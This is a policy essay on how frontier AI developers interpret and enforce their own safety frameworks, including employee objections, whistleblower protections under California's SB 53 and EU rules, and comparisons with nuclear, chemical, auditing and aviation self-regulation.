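Other researchers tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers on real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. They suggested that people resist such exercises more when they are invested in the outcome. An AI team that has spent a year on a model may have more invested than a business student who cares about a grade.

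### What a developer could try

No experiment described here involved AI staff, so any lesson for a developer is an inference. The agents favoured their clients even when they gained nothing from it, so the safest inference is probably that a reviewer who reports to the head of a product may favour its launch even if her salary doesn't depend on it. Microsoft's champions, who work in the product groups, can explain what a requirement means, but somebody outside the group should decide the close cases.

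An outside reviewer can also be biased. The auditors approved more accounts when they imagined the company had hired them, so it matters whom a reviewer answers to. Stark and Milyavsky cite research in which accountability made people less eager to settle on a quick answer, but Moore and colleagues point out that people accountable to someone whose preferences they know tend to move toward those preferences. A reviewer would therefore do better to answer to people who want to know whether the decision was right than to people who want approval.

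A company could also limit what a reader knows. In the invented dispute over a 12-point gain on biology problems, it could give someone on an unrelated project the clause and the scores, but not the model's name or launch date. She would then interpret "material" before knowing what depended on it, like the negotiators who learned their side late. This would be difficult in a small company, where she could guess which model it was. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in real lawsuits, because people in an accident know from the start which side they are on.

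A developer can partly avoid that limit by deciding doubtful cases when it adopts a clause. For example, before publishing its table of safeguards in April 2025, OpenAI could have written down whether the misalignment safeguards applied to a model with High cyber capability and no proven autonomy. The answer would have been on file ten months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Deciding early removes the pressure of a particular launch, but the company still has a general interest in lenient rules. Its staff know they will have to comply with whatever they write, whereas the negotiators who learned their side late could have ended up on either one.

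It is less clear that a reviewer should form her own view before reading the product team's memo, even though first impressions tend to stick. Moore and colleagues tested something similar with auditors. Half worked out the right accounting before judging the company's version and half did so afterwards, and the order made no significant difference.

Time pressure may matter more. Stark and Milyavsky found more bias among students with a strong need for closure, a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. They also cite research in which time pressure increased that need. If the same is true of engineers, the week before a launch is a bad time to interpret a clause. A company could set a deadline for teams to raise doubtful clauses, or postpone the launch if one comes up later.

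Whoever decides how a clause applies should first have to write down the best arguments against their own reading. Where possible, the clause should also ask for a prediction. For example, it could ask "Would a panel of outside experts say that this gain requires new tests?" instead of "Is this gain material?", which lets readers apply their own idea of what matters. The question about the panel is also closer to the one on which listing weaknesses helped.

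The students in *Creating Convergence* didn't have to show their lists of weaknesses to the other side or the judge, so they had no reason to hold back. At a developer, such a list might end up with an auditor or in a lawsuit, so a cautious employee might include only harmless weaknesses. If the company let her keep the list private, she would probably be more candid, but nobody could check whether she took the exercise seriously. The company could let her write a private list first and then require a signed statement of the strongest objection and why she rejected it, though no experiment has tested that combination.

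A company can also score predictions. It could send a sample of decided cases to a real panel without saying how staff had decided them. Suppose a reader says in each of 20 cases that there is an 80% chance the panel will agree with her lenient reading. She should expect it to agree in about 16. If it agrees in only 11, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because accurate estimates would produce a result that bad only about 1% of the time. That would give her a kind of correction that lawyers rarely get from trials, and the company would know whose readings to check.

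## Whether staff can challenge a reading they think is wrong

A self-serving reading does less harm if a colleague can make someone else review it before launch. Colleagues often know which tests the company ran and what depended on the reading, while outsiders may learn of a doubtful reading only once the product is on sale. But colleagues would be disputing their own employer's reading.

### A dispute over one word at Anthropic

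Suppose an engineer at Anthropic who measures how fast the company's models are improving is worried about a clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under that clause, one way to cross the threshold for automating AI research is a dramatic acceleration of progress "for reasons that likely relate to" automation. Anthropic's more detailed explanation of the test requires only that progress has doubled and that it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

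Suppose progress has doubled, the other conditions hold, and everyone agrees there is a 35% chance that automation is substantially responsible. Automation's responsibility is then plausible but not likely. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, applies the "likely" standard and decides that the company has not crossed the threshold. The engineer applies the "plausible" standard and thinks it has. She probably has the better argument, since the detailed sentence is meant to explain the general one, but the officer's reading isn't absurd.

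Crossing this threshold can require Anthropic to get an outside review of its Risk Report, so the officer's reading can also determine whether an outsider has to examine the officer's reasoning.

Under the noncompliance policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the engineer could first ask informally whether this might be a violation. An informal question is easier to ask because it doesn't count as a report, but for the same reason it doesn't trigger the duties that follow a report. If ten employees asked about the same clause and each was reassured, the board might never hear of it.

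If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates the report, and record what it found. It updates the board every quarter on these reports, including those it rejects. The wait for the next update would average about six and a half weeks and could reach thirteen, long enough for the company to release a model. Anthropic promises to tell the board sooner only if it has substantiated the report and found a material safety risk.

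An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified. If only six people measure the rate of progress, the officer can guess who wrote the report. Anthropic's decision in July 2026 to guarantee unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance, adds to the problem. Anyone who cites a passage that only this group can read reveals to the company that they belong to it, and an employee outside the group may never see the passage. Anthropic also relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. A group of 200 still has many potential objectors, provided that it includes some people who aren't close to the decision.

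### When the complaint is about the officer

By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer investigates reports of noncompliance, including an engineer's complaint about the officer's own reading. Even an honest officer who already thought the engineer was wrong will probably still think so after investigating.

Anthropic has partly provided for this. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the first public version of the policy sent complaints about the officer to Anthropic's president. In version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promised staff a choice of recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The July revision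 left both promises unchanged.

These arrangements may still send the complaint back to someone who made the decision. The executive could be the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the officer. The board member could also be an executive, because the RSP doesn't require a director from outside management.

It is also unclear whether a disputed reading "concerns the conduct" of the officer. It clearly would if the officer had hidden a test result. But the engineer only thinks the officer misinterpreted a word, and if Anthropic takes "conduct" to mean misconduct, it need not send her report to a board member.

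The officer could also deny that there is anything to report. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed "if we determine" that the conditions hold, and the officer decides what the conditions mean. On this view, the company complied because the right person made the determination. The engineer would reply that authority to interpret a clause doesn't include authority to ignore its words. The RSP leaves open whether an unreasonable interpretation is itself noncompliance. Anthropic could add a sentence to the RSP to settle this, and could name someone other than the officer to decide such cases.

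She might do better to object earlier, while Anthropic is still drafting the Risk Report. Anthropic asks staff for criticism of a draft's methods and reasoning. After approving the report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send that feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision. An objection made this way reaches both bodies without anyone having to agree that it describes a violation, and probably sooner than it would in a quarterly update. The Trust can then request an outside review.

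The feedback still arrives after the two executives have decided. Anthropic has also loosened the procedure a little. In February it promised that separate internal reviewers would provide comprehensive feedback, but now it promises only to ask for it. Asking more people may produce better criticism, but colleagues can ignore a general request, unlike a named reviewer who has a duty to look for weaknesses.

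### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI policies. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, for example about noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI adopted this version of the policy on January 12, 2026, less than four weeks before it released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. An OpenAI engineer who read the table in the framework as the critics did could have taken her objection to the release to the Compliance team, anonymously if she preferred. It would have counted as a safety concern without her having to argue that anyone had committed a violation.

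But Compliance would not have had to decide what the table meant. When staff escalate a safety concern, the team tries to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. It consults experts and can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The Safety Advisory Group had already supported the finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so Compliance could have concluded that the right people had made the decision and closed the matter without answering the engineer's question.

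OpenAI has a sensible reason for this approach, since people who work on AI safety often disagree in good faith, and formally investigating every disagreement would leave a company little time for other work. The company asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is reasonable advice about judgments of risk, but it works less well for disputes over what a rule's wording means, because people can mean well, debate a decision thoroughly and still break the rule.

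The engineer might have got a formal investigation instead of a consultation if she had reported "a violation of SB 53" rather than "noncompliance with the framework". SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so even an unintentional departure from the Preparedness Framework can break the law. OpenAI counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct regardless of intent, and its investigators try to determine whether a violation occurred. Few engineers would think to report the problem this way without a lawyer, but a company could easily teach them to.

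AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. The nonprofit had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on an earlier version and thought the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. It welcomed OpenAI's promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but those promises appear in the section on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI sets no deadline and says only that Compliance will follow up when the review ends.

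AIWI also found no way to appeal. That is a serious omission for disputes about wording, because the experts Compliance consults may have advised on the original decision.

An employee who thinks a rule is being misread can get her concern heard more easily at OpenAI. She is more likely to get a finding on it at Anthropic, but only if the company accepts that her complaint is about noncompliance.

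Much less is known about other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of its AI Safety Index, records whether companies said their policy was public. OpenAI said its policy was, xAI said it had a private one, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer. Anthropic also described its policy as private, but by December 18, 2025 it had published the part on RSP noncompliance. AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs as of January 2026. A private policy may be good, but job applicants can't compare it with others, and outside experts can't point out gaps in it as they did with OpenAI's.

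### Who has legal protection in California

SB 53 makes some of these arrangements legally mandatory. According to the text on FindLaw, a large developer must give "covered employees" an anonymous internal way to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with anyone the report accuses.

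Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one would cover only some members of the safety team. The developer will usually be the first to interpret the term, and a narrow reading would let fewer people use the anonymous channel to challenge its other readings. OpenAI doesn't limit who may use its anonymous line, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company reads the term broadly.

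The protection against retaliation is broader than the right to the channel. Covered employees are protected if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to look into the problem. Under an older California law, all employees are protected if they report a violation of any statute to the government or to someone in the company who can deal with it. LawAI points out that such violations now include a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Contractors are generally not protected, although AI companies often hire them to test models. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but AIWI warns that workers usually can't enforce a company's promises in such a policy in court.

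To be protected, an employee who disputes the meaning of a clause needs "reasonable cause to believe" that what she discloses shows a violation, but she doesn't have to be right. Someone with a far-fetched reading might not meet that test. The OpenAI engineer probably would have, since several outsiders, including a lawyer, thought OpenAI had misread the table.

LawAI points out a risk for covered employees who use SB 53's anonymous channel. They may use it if they report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause. An employee who sincerely holds a weak reading can therefore report it, but if the company identifies and punishes her, she may have no claim under the law's retaliation section. The law also doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify her.

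The engineer at Anthropic is in a weaker position than the one at OpenAI. Her dispute is about the RSP, which isn't the document Anthropic adopted to comply with SB 53. For the law to cover her dispute, she would have to make a different argument, perhaps that Anthropic misled the public by writing in a Risk Report that it hadn't crossed the threshold. If that failed, she would have to rely on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate.

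The rules of proof favour employees who do qualify. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer a month after she reports a violation. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. If she does, the company must prove, by the more demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court to intervene before the case ends, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

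The state's fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the framework. The fine alone gives a company little reason not to retaliate against an employee, but her lawsuit and the publicity could each cost it much more.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the law for leaving too much to employees. Developers have to publish a general assessment of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to report a specific danger before it causes harm. An employee who knows of one has to decide whether it is grave enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk and whether she is "covered", and if she is unsure, she might reasonably keep quiet.

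### A European duty to allow argument

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by covering ordinary disagreement as well as reports of wrongdoing. Developers who sign it promise to assign clear responsibilities for risk, provide the resources to manage it, and promote "a healthy risk culture", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

According to Kodama and Chen, Measures 8.2 and 8.3 require a company to let staff openly discuss and challenge decisions about risk, and to maintain channels for their concerns. The company must also give its risk teams adequate resources, keep them independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. The duty to allow challenge easily covers an engineer who thinks a colleague has misread "plausible", because she doesn't have to allege a violation or predict a catastrophe.

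The requirement about incentives could matter even more. A risk assessor who owns shares in her employer may have an incentive to underestimate the risk. The European Commission could ask a company how it reconciles such shareholdings with the Code. The company might answer that salaries, promotions and professional pride outweigh the shares, and the Commission would have to judge whether that was true.

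The Code also advises signatories to resolve doubts about how to interpret its safety chapter in good faith, taking into account the probability and severity of harm. An employee could cite this advice to argue for a more cautious reading when the possible harm is grave. It doesn't apply directly to the wording of a company's own framework, but a developer could adopt the same principle there, which would help dissenting employees a great deal.

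Signatories must tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe is true. California also requires notice, either on permanent display or in a yearly message that each covered employee acknowledges. As with a compulsory course, employees may acknowledge the message but not remember where to report a concern months later.

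A duty to promote a culture is hard to enforce, because a company could keep a hotline open and send its yearly message while managers quietly stopped inviting objectors to meetings. Employees whose contracts come under EU law have a firmer right, according to Kodama and Chen, because the EU's Whistleblowing Directive was due to protect them, starting in August 2026, from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

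OpenAI makes its clearest promise on disputed wording in its appendix for the EU, which protects good-faith reports of potential breaches of EU law "where there is uncertainty about the interpretation, application, or compliance status of such law". An engineer in Dublin who suspects that OpenAI has misread the AI Act is therefore plainly covered. The appendix doesn't cover her colleague in San Francisco or disputes about OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI could easily extend the same protection to both.

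### How risky it is to report internally

AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. In 2021, 75% of those whose cases succeeded had first raised the problem inside their company. Of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had first reported internally.

The 95% sounds as if reporting internally were almost certain to end badly, but it would be high even if the risk were the same for everyone, because most whistleblowers start inside. Suppose both figures described the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 suffered retaliation. Of the 750 who reported internally first, 95 would have suffered it, or about 13%. Of the other 250, five would have, or 2%. Internal reporting would then be about six times as risky, but most people who did it would have come to no harm. (The 13% depends on the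 invented total of 100, whereas the ratio does not.)

The figures don't really describe the same people, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about, and a person who goes straight to a regulator may stay unknown. The people in the figures also aren't AI engineers disputing a clause. An engineer who says in a meeting that "material" ought to cover a 12-point gain probably runs much less risk than a colleague who reports fraud, though her risk may be higher if the launch is a week away and her objection would stop it.

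AIWI advises staff with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before using an internal channel. This is sound advice for the individual, but a poor sign for a system meant to catch mistakes early. If people need a lawyer before they can safely question a threshold, most will wait until they are sure something is badly wrong.

Developers could show whether their reporting channels deserve more trust. AIWI wants them to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation, and how satisfied reporters are with the process. Anthropic has said it will monitor compliance with its noncompliance policy and have outsiders review it, which AIWI considers a first among frontier developers.

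The number of reports would be hard to interpret alone, because a company with no reports in a year may have made no mistakes or may have staff who don't trust the hotline. The share of anonymous reports would help. If it fell from 30 of 40 one year to 10 of 40 the next, staff would probably have become less afraid to give their names. For disputes over wording, the most useful number would be how often a challenge changed the company's reading, since employees would have little reason to bring challenges that never succeed.

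### Dissent outside the channels

Some staff have gone public instead. In 2024 the main obstacle to this was contracts such as OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company. AIWI reports that after these agreements drew public attention that May, OpenAI dropped the clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements.

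In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's other agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI's policy now allows staff to go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

A month before that complaint, former OpenAI employees and others signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists its four requests to AI companies. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and to set up a verifiable anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and independent organisations. They also wanted staff to be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets,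 and asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

Companies and lawmakers have since met much of the request about criticism. In the RSP, for example, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The anonymous process exists only in part, because California requires large developers to run one internally and share the reports with directors, but no independent organisation receives them.

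The last request has made the least progress. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. In a post accompanying its policy, OpenAI (2026) said that, partly because of national security, it still forbids revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The EU protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities fail to act in time. OpenAI's caution is understandable, since an engineer who published details of a weakness in a weapons filter could cause the harm she wanted to prevent. But a dispute over a clause often depends on confidential test results, so an employee who may discuss only the wording can't show the public why the dispute matters.

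In July 2026, AI staff again went outside internal channels, with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Policies for reporting noncompliance are of little use to people who object to the pace of development itself. An employee who thinks Anthropic has followed its policy exactly, but that the policy is too weak, has no violation to report. An OpenAI employee with the same objection could raise it as a safety concern, but largely to the executives who chose the policy.

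## How self-regulation and certification have worked in other industries

In some older industries, experts from other companies or from a body funded by the whole industry also examine a company's safety policy. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose in industries that the public and the government thought were unsafe or unable to control themselves. Many people now think this of AI, so the older arrangements are worth studying.

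### Nuclear power

In 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose directors are mostly chief executives of those companies. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked at the time and examines whether oil companies could copy it.

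The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, writes the binding rules. INPO adds performance objectives and guides to good practice. Each utility trains its own operators, but INPO must evaluate and accredit the training programmes. At the time of the inquiry, it did so every 24 months. Its inspectors also assess how operators and their trainers perform in simulator exercises.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each of the 66 US nuclear power sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the site. The inspectors looked at how people behaved as well as at the equipment, and INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat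 safety as ticking boxes. It matched industry pay so it could hire people who knew as much as the people they inspected. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million for each of the 104 reactors.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at that meeting. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants that got a 1.

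The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged plants with top grades less. By 2011 no utility had tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer how it would get equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO's authority was in doubt until it dealt with Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff who slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. These concerns led the NRC to shut the plant. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

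According to the oil spill commission, the industry's rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. These figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Peach Bottom is better evidence that INPO could act against a member, but that was a single case. The public can't check INPO's judgment because INPO keeps the grades secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

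In his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees thought the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox's summary of his work in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO benefited from dealing with few companies, from regulation that had reduced competition between them, and from having the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC.

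The oil spill commission thought the model would only partly suit the oil industry. Oil companies had plenty of money, and one company's blowout had damaged them all. The government could also make membership a condition of drilling, since it controls the seabed. But nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new places with new equipment that they don't want competitors to see. Oil companies also worried that joint safety work might expose them to antitrust claims.

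AI developers resemble the oil companies in most of these respects. But some of their differences from the nuclear utilities may matter less than they seem to, because the utilities also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island. One official described a utility in those years as an "island unto itself".

The commission insisted that a safety institute for the oil industry be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. But in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety under the American Petroleum Institute.

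### Chemicals

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to follow it.

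The association wrote six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste of no specified size, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. The association taught the codes through workshops and meetings. Each company then graded its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so for breaking the codes.

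This industry's arrangement was the closest of the four to today's frontier safety frameworks. But researchers could check its results independently, because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals.

King and Lenox used those reports to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and type of product. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies. In some models they improved more slowly, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences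 between companies.

Companies that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme could hide poor performers, because outsiders couldn't tell from membership alone whether a company was making an effort. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later concluded, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that joining made pollution worse. In the published version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel out about three and a half years of the industry's usual progress. An earlier draft had put the increase at 7% to 9% in several versions of the analysis, so its size is uncertain.

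The same two economists then studied accidents and found the opposite. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate covers accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

This result does not show up in the raw figures. In the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. Companies with dangerous plants may have been more eager to join. To account for this, the economists used the share of a company's toxic emissions that clean-air law regulated most strictly, because a higher share made the company more likely to join but had no direct effect on its accidents.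 A company that already had to cut its emissions gave up little by promising to do so, and could gain good publicity. The equipment that removes these pollutants does little to prevent explosions or falls.

The economists' main estimate implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year. That is nearly four times the rate at non-member plants, which is hard to believe unless the members' plants were far more dangerous to begin with. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant. When the economists matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a fall of about 30% from the rate members would otherwise have had, which seems more plausible.

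A programme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution because companies often have more reason to prevent accidents and can do so more easily. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, through lawsuits and insurance premiums, and that its workers want to avoid being hurt. Managers can often prevent accidents by giving safety more attention, and a chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with other chief executives has a reason to do so. Reducing pollution usually takes expensive new equipment. Much of the pollution was also legal, so the company would have paid for the equipment while its neighbours got most of the benefit.

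If that explanation is right, AI developers' codes should work best on dangers that would hurt the developer. A company spends billions to make its model weights, so it will probably protect them from thieves fairly well without much outside pressure. A biological attack would mostly harm strangers, but Anthropic's policy gave the company a financial reason to guard against one by making its biological weapons filters a condition of selling its models.

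Responsible Care may also have done more for the industry's reputation than for its neighbours. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* reports that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major crisis, and fell after the industry created an institution to regulate itself. That benefits the other companies, but if a competitor's accident hurts them less, they have less reason to press careless competitors to improve.

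### When outsiders began to certify chemical companies

Critics of Responsible Care wanted outside certification, and the industry eventually required it. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the association added voluntary peer review in 1996. In 2002 it announced a redesign, partly because legislation by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited outside auditor to certify its headquarters and plants, and had to renew the certificate every three years.

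Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss, because every plant in the study had emissions and could measure them.

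The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals, assigning responsibility and reviewing progress, but didn't limit its emissions or check whether its goals were demanding. A company could have an orderly system and pollute as much as before. An AI developer's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation, and so does an audit of whether a developer followed a framework that it wrote itself.

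The certification studies compare the programme with and without auditors. They don't show that outside checks are useless when someone outside the company has also set a demanding target.

### Auditing

Until 2002 American audit firms largely regulated themselves. Their professional association wrote the auditing standards, and the firms reviewed one another every three years. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen came out at about the time that Andersen's client Enron collapsed.

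INPO also relied on peers, and the difference in results probably has to do with what the peers stood to lose. A meltdown at one nuclear plant could have closed the others, whereas Andersen's competitors took over its clients when it collapsed. Accounting firms that reviewed each other also had a reason to be lenient, and no insurer charged them more for a poor review.

Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes the standards for audits of public companies, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine firms or bar people from auditing. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and the SEC oversees it. Its staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board looks for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest. Even so, finding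 this many problems shows that the board does checking that the firms hadn't done for one another.

Some auditors responded to the new inspections by cheating. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how senior staff at KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine. They had people revise the working papers for those audits after KPMG had issued its reports.

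The SEC also found widespread cheating on KPMG's internal training exams. Auditors who had passed sent their answers to colleagues. Partners in charge of audits exchanged answers with each other and asked their subordinates for them. Some staff lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and at times passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. The SEC had ordered some of this training as a penalty for earlier audit failures. In 2020 the SEC also charged three former KPMG partners individually over the exams and their conduct during the investigation.

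Three years after KPMG's case, SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) announced that EY had admitted that, over several years, a significant number of its auditors cheated on the ethics part of the exams required to become an accountant and on courses they needed to keep their licences. Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* (2022) reported that almost 50 had shared answers to the ethics exam between 2017 and 2021, and that hundreds more had cheated on the courses. EY also gave SEC investigators the impression that it had no current problem with cheating, although it already knew of a possible case, and it didn't correct this when its own inquiry confirmed the cheating.

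Fifty people is a small number for a firm of EY's size, and neither case shows that most auditors cheat. But the number includes only those who were caught, and many of their colleagues must have seen the emails. This should worry anyone who relies on certificates, because KPMG's training figures would have shown staff passing their exams. An AI developer that reports a 99% completion rate is asking people to trust the same sort of record, usually without an exam.

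Moving the exam outside the company isn't enough to prevent cheating. People at EY could still share answers to an ethics exam that was required for a public licence. A licence for AI engineers would probably need supervised exams with new questions, and an investigator with the power to demand emails. In the KPMG and EY cases, regulators with that power uncovered much more than a training record would have shown.

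### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft designs but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The oil spill commission mentions this practice as one way to use expertise that a government can't afford to hire. Boeing pays the employees who certify parts of its designs, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they certify. The FAA used to appoint and supervise these engineers individually. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed them in a unit that the FAA oversees.

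Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee described several occasions on which Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf had failed to protect the FAA's interests. One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that didn't work, but didn't tell the FAA. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certifying employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

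Boeing therefore had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused any particular mistake, or that the people who perceived it gave in to it. But an independent check is much less useful if the people doing it are afraid to report interference.

In 2020, Congress passed a reform law that set up a group of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and the company unit that does certification work for the FAA. The experts reported in February 2024, several weeks after a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. They had read thousands of pages of Boeing's documents, studied its surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people, but they had not investigated the accident.

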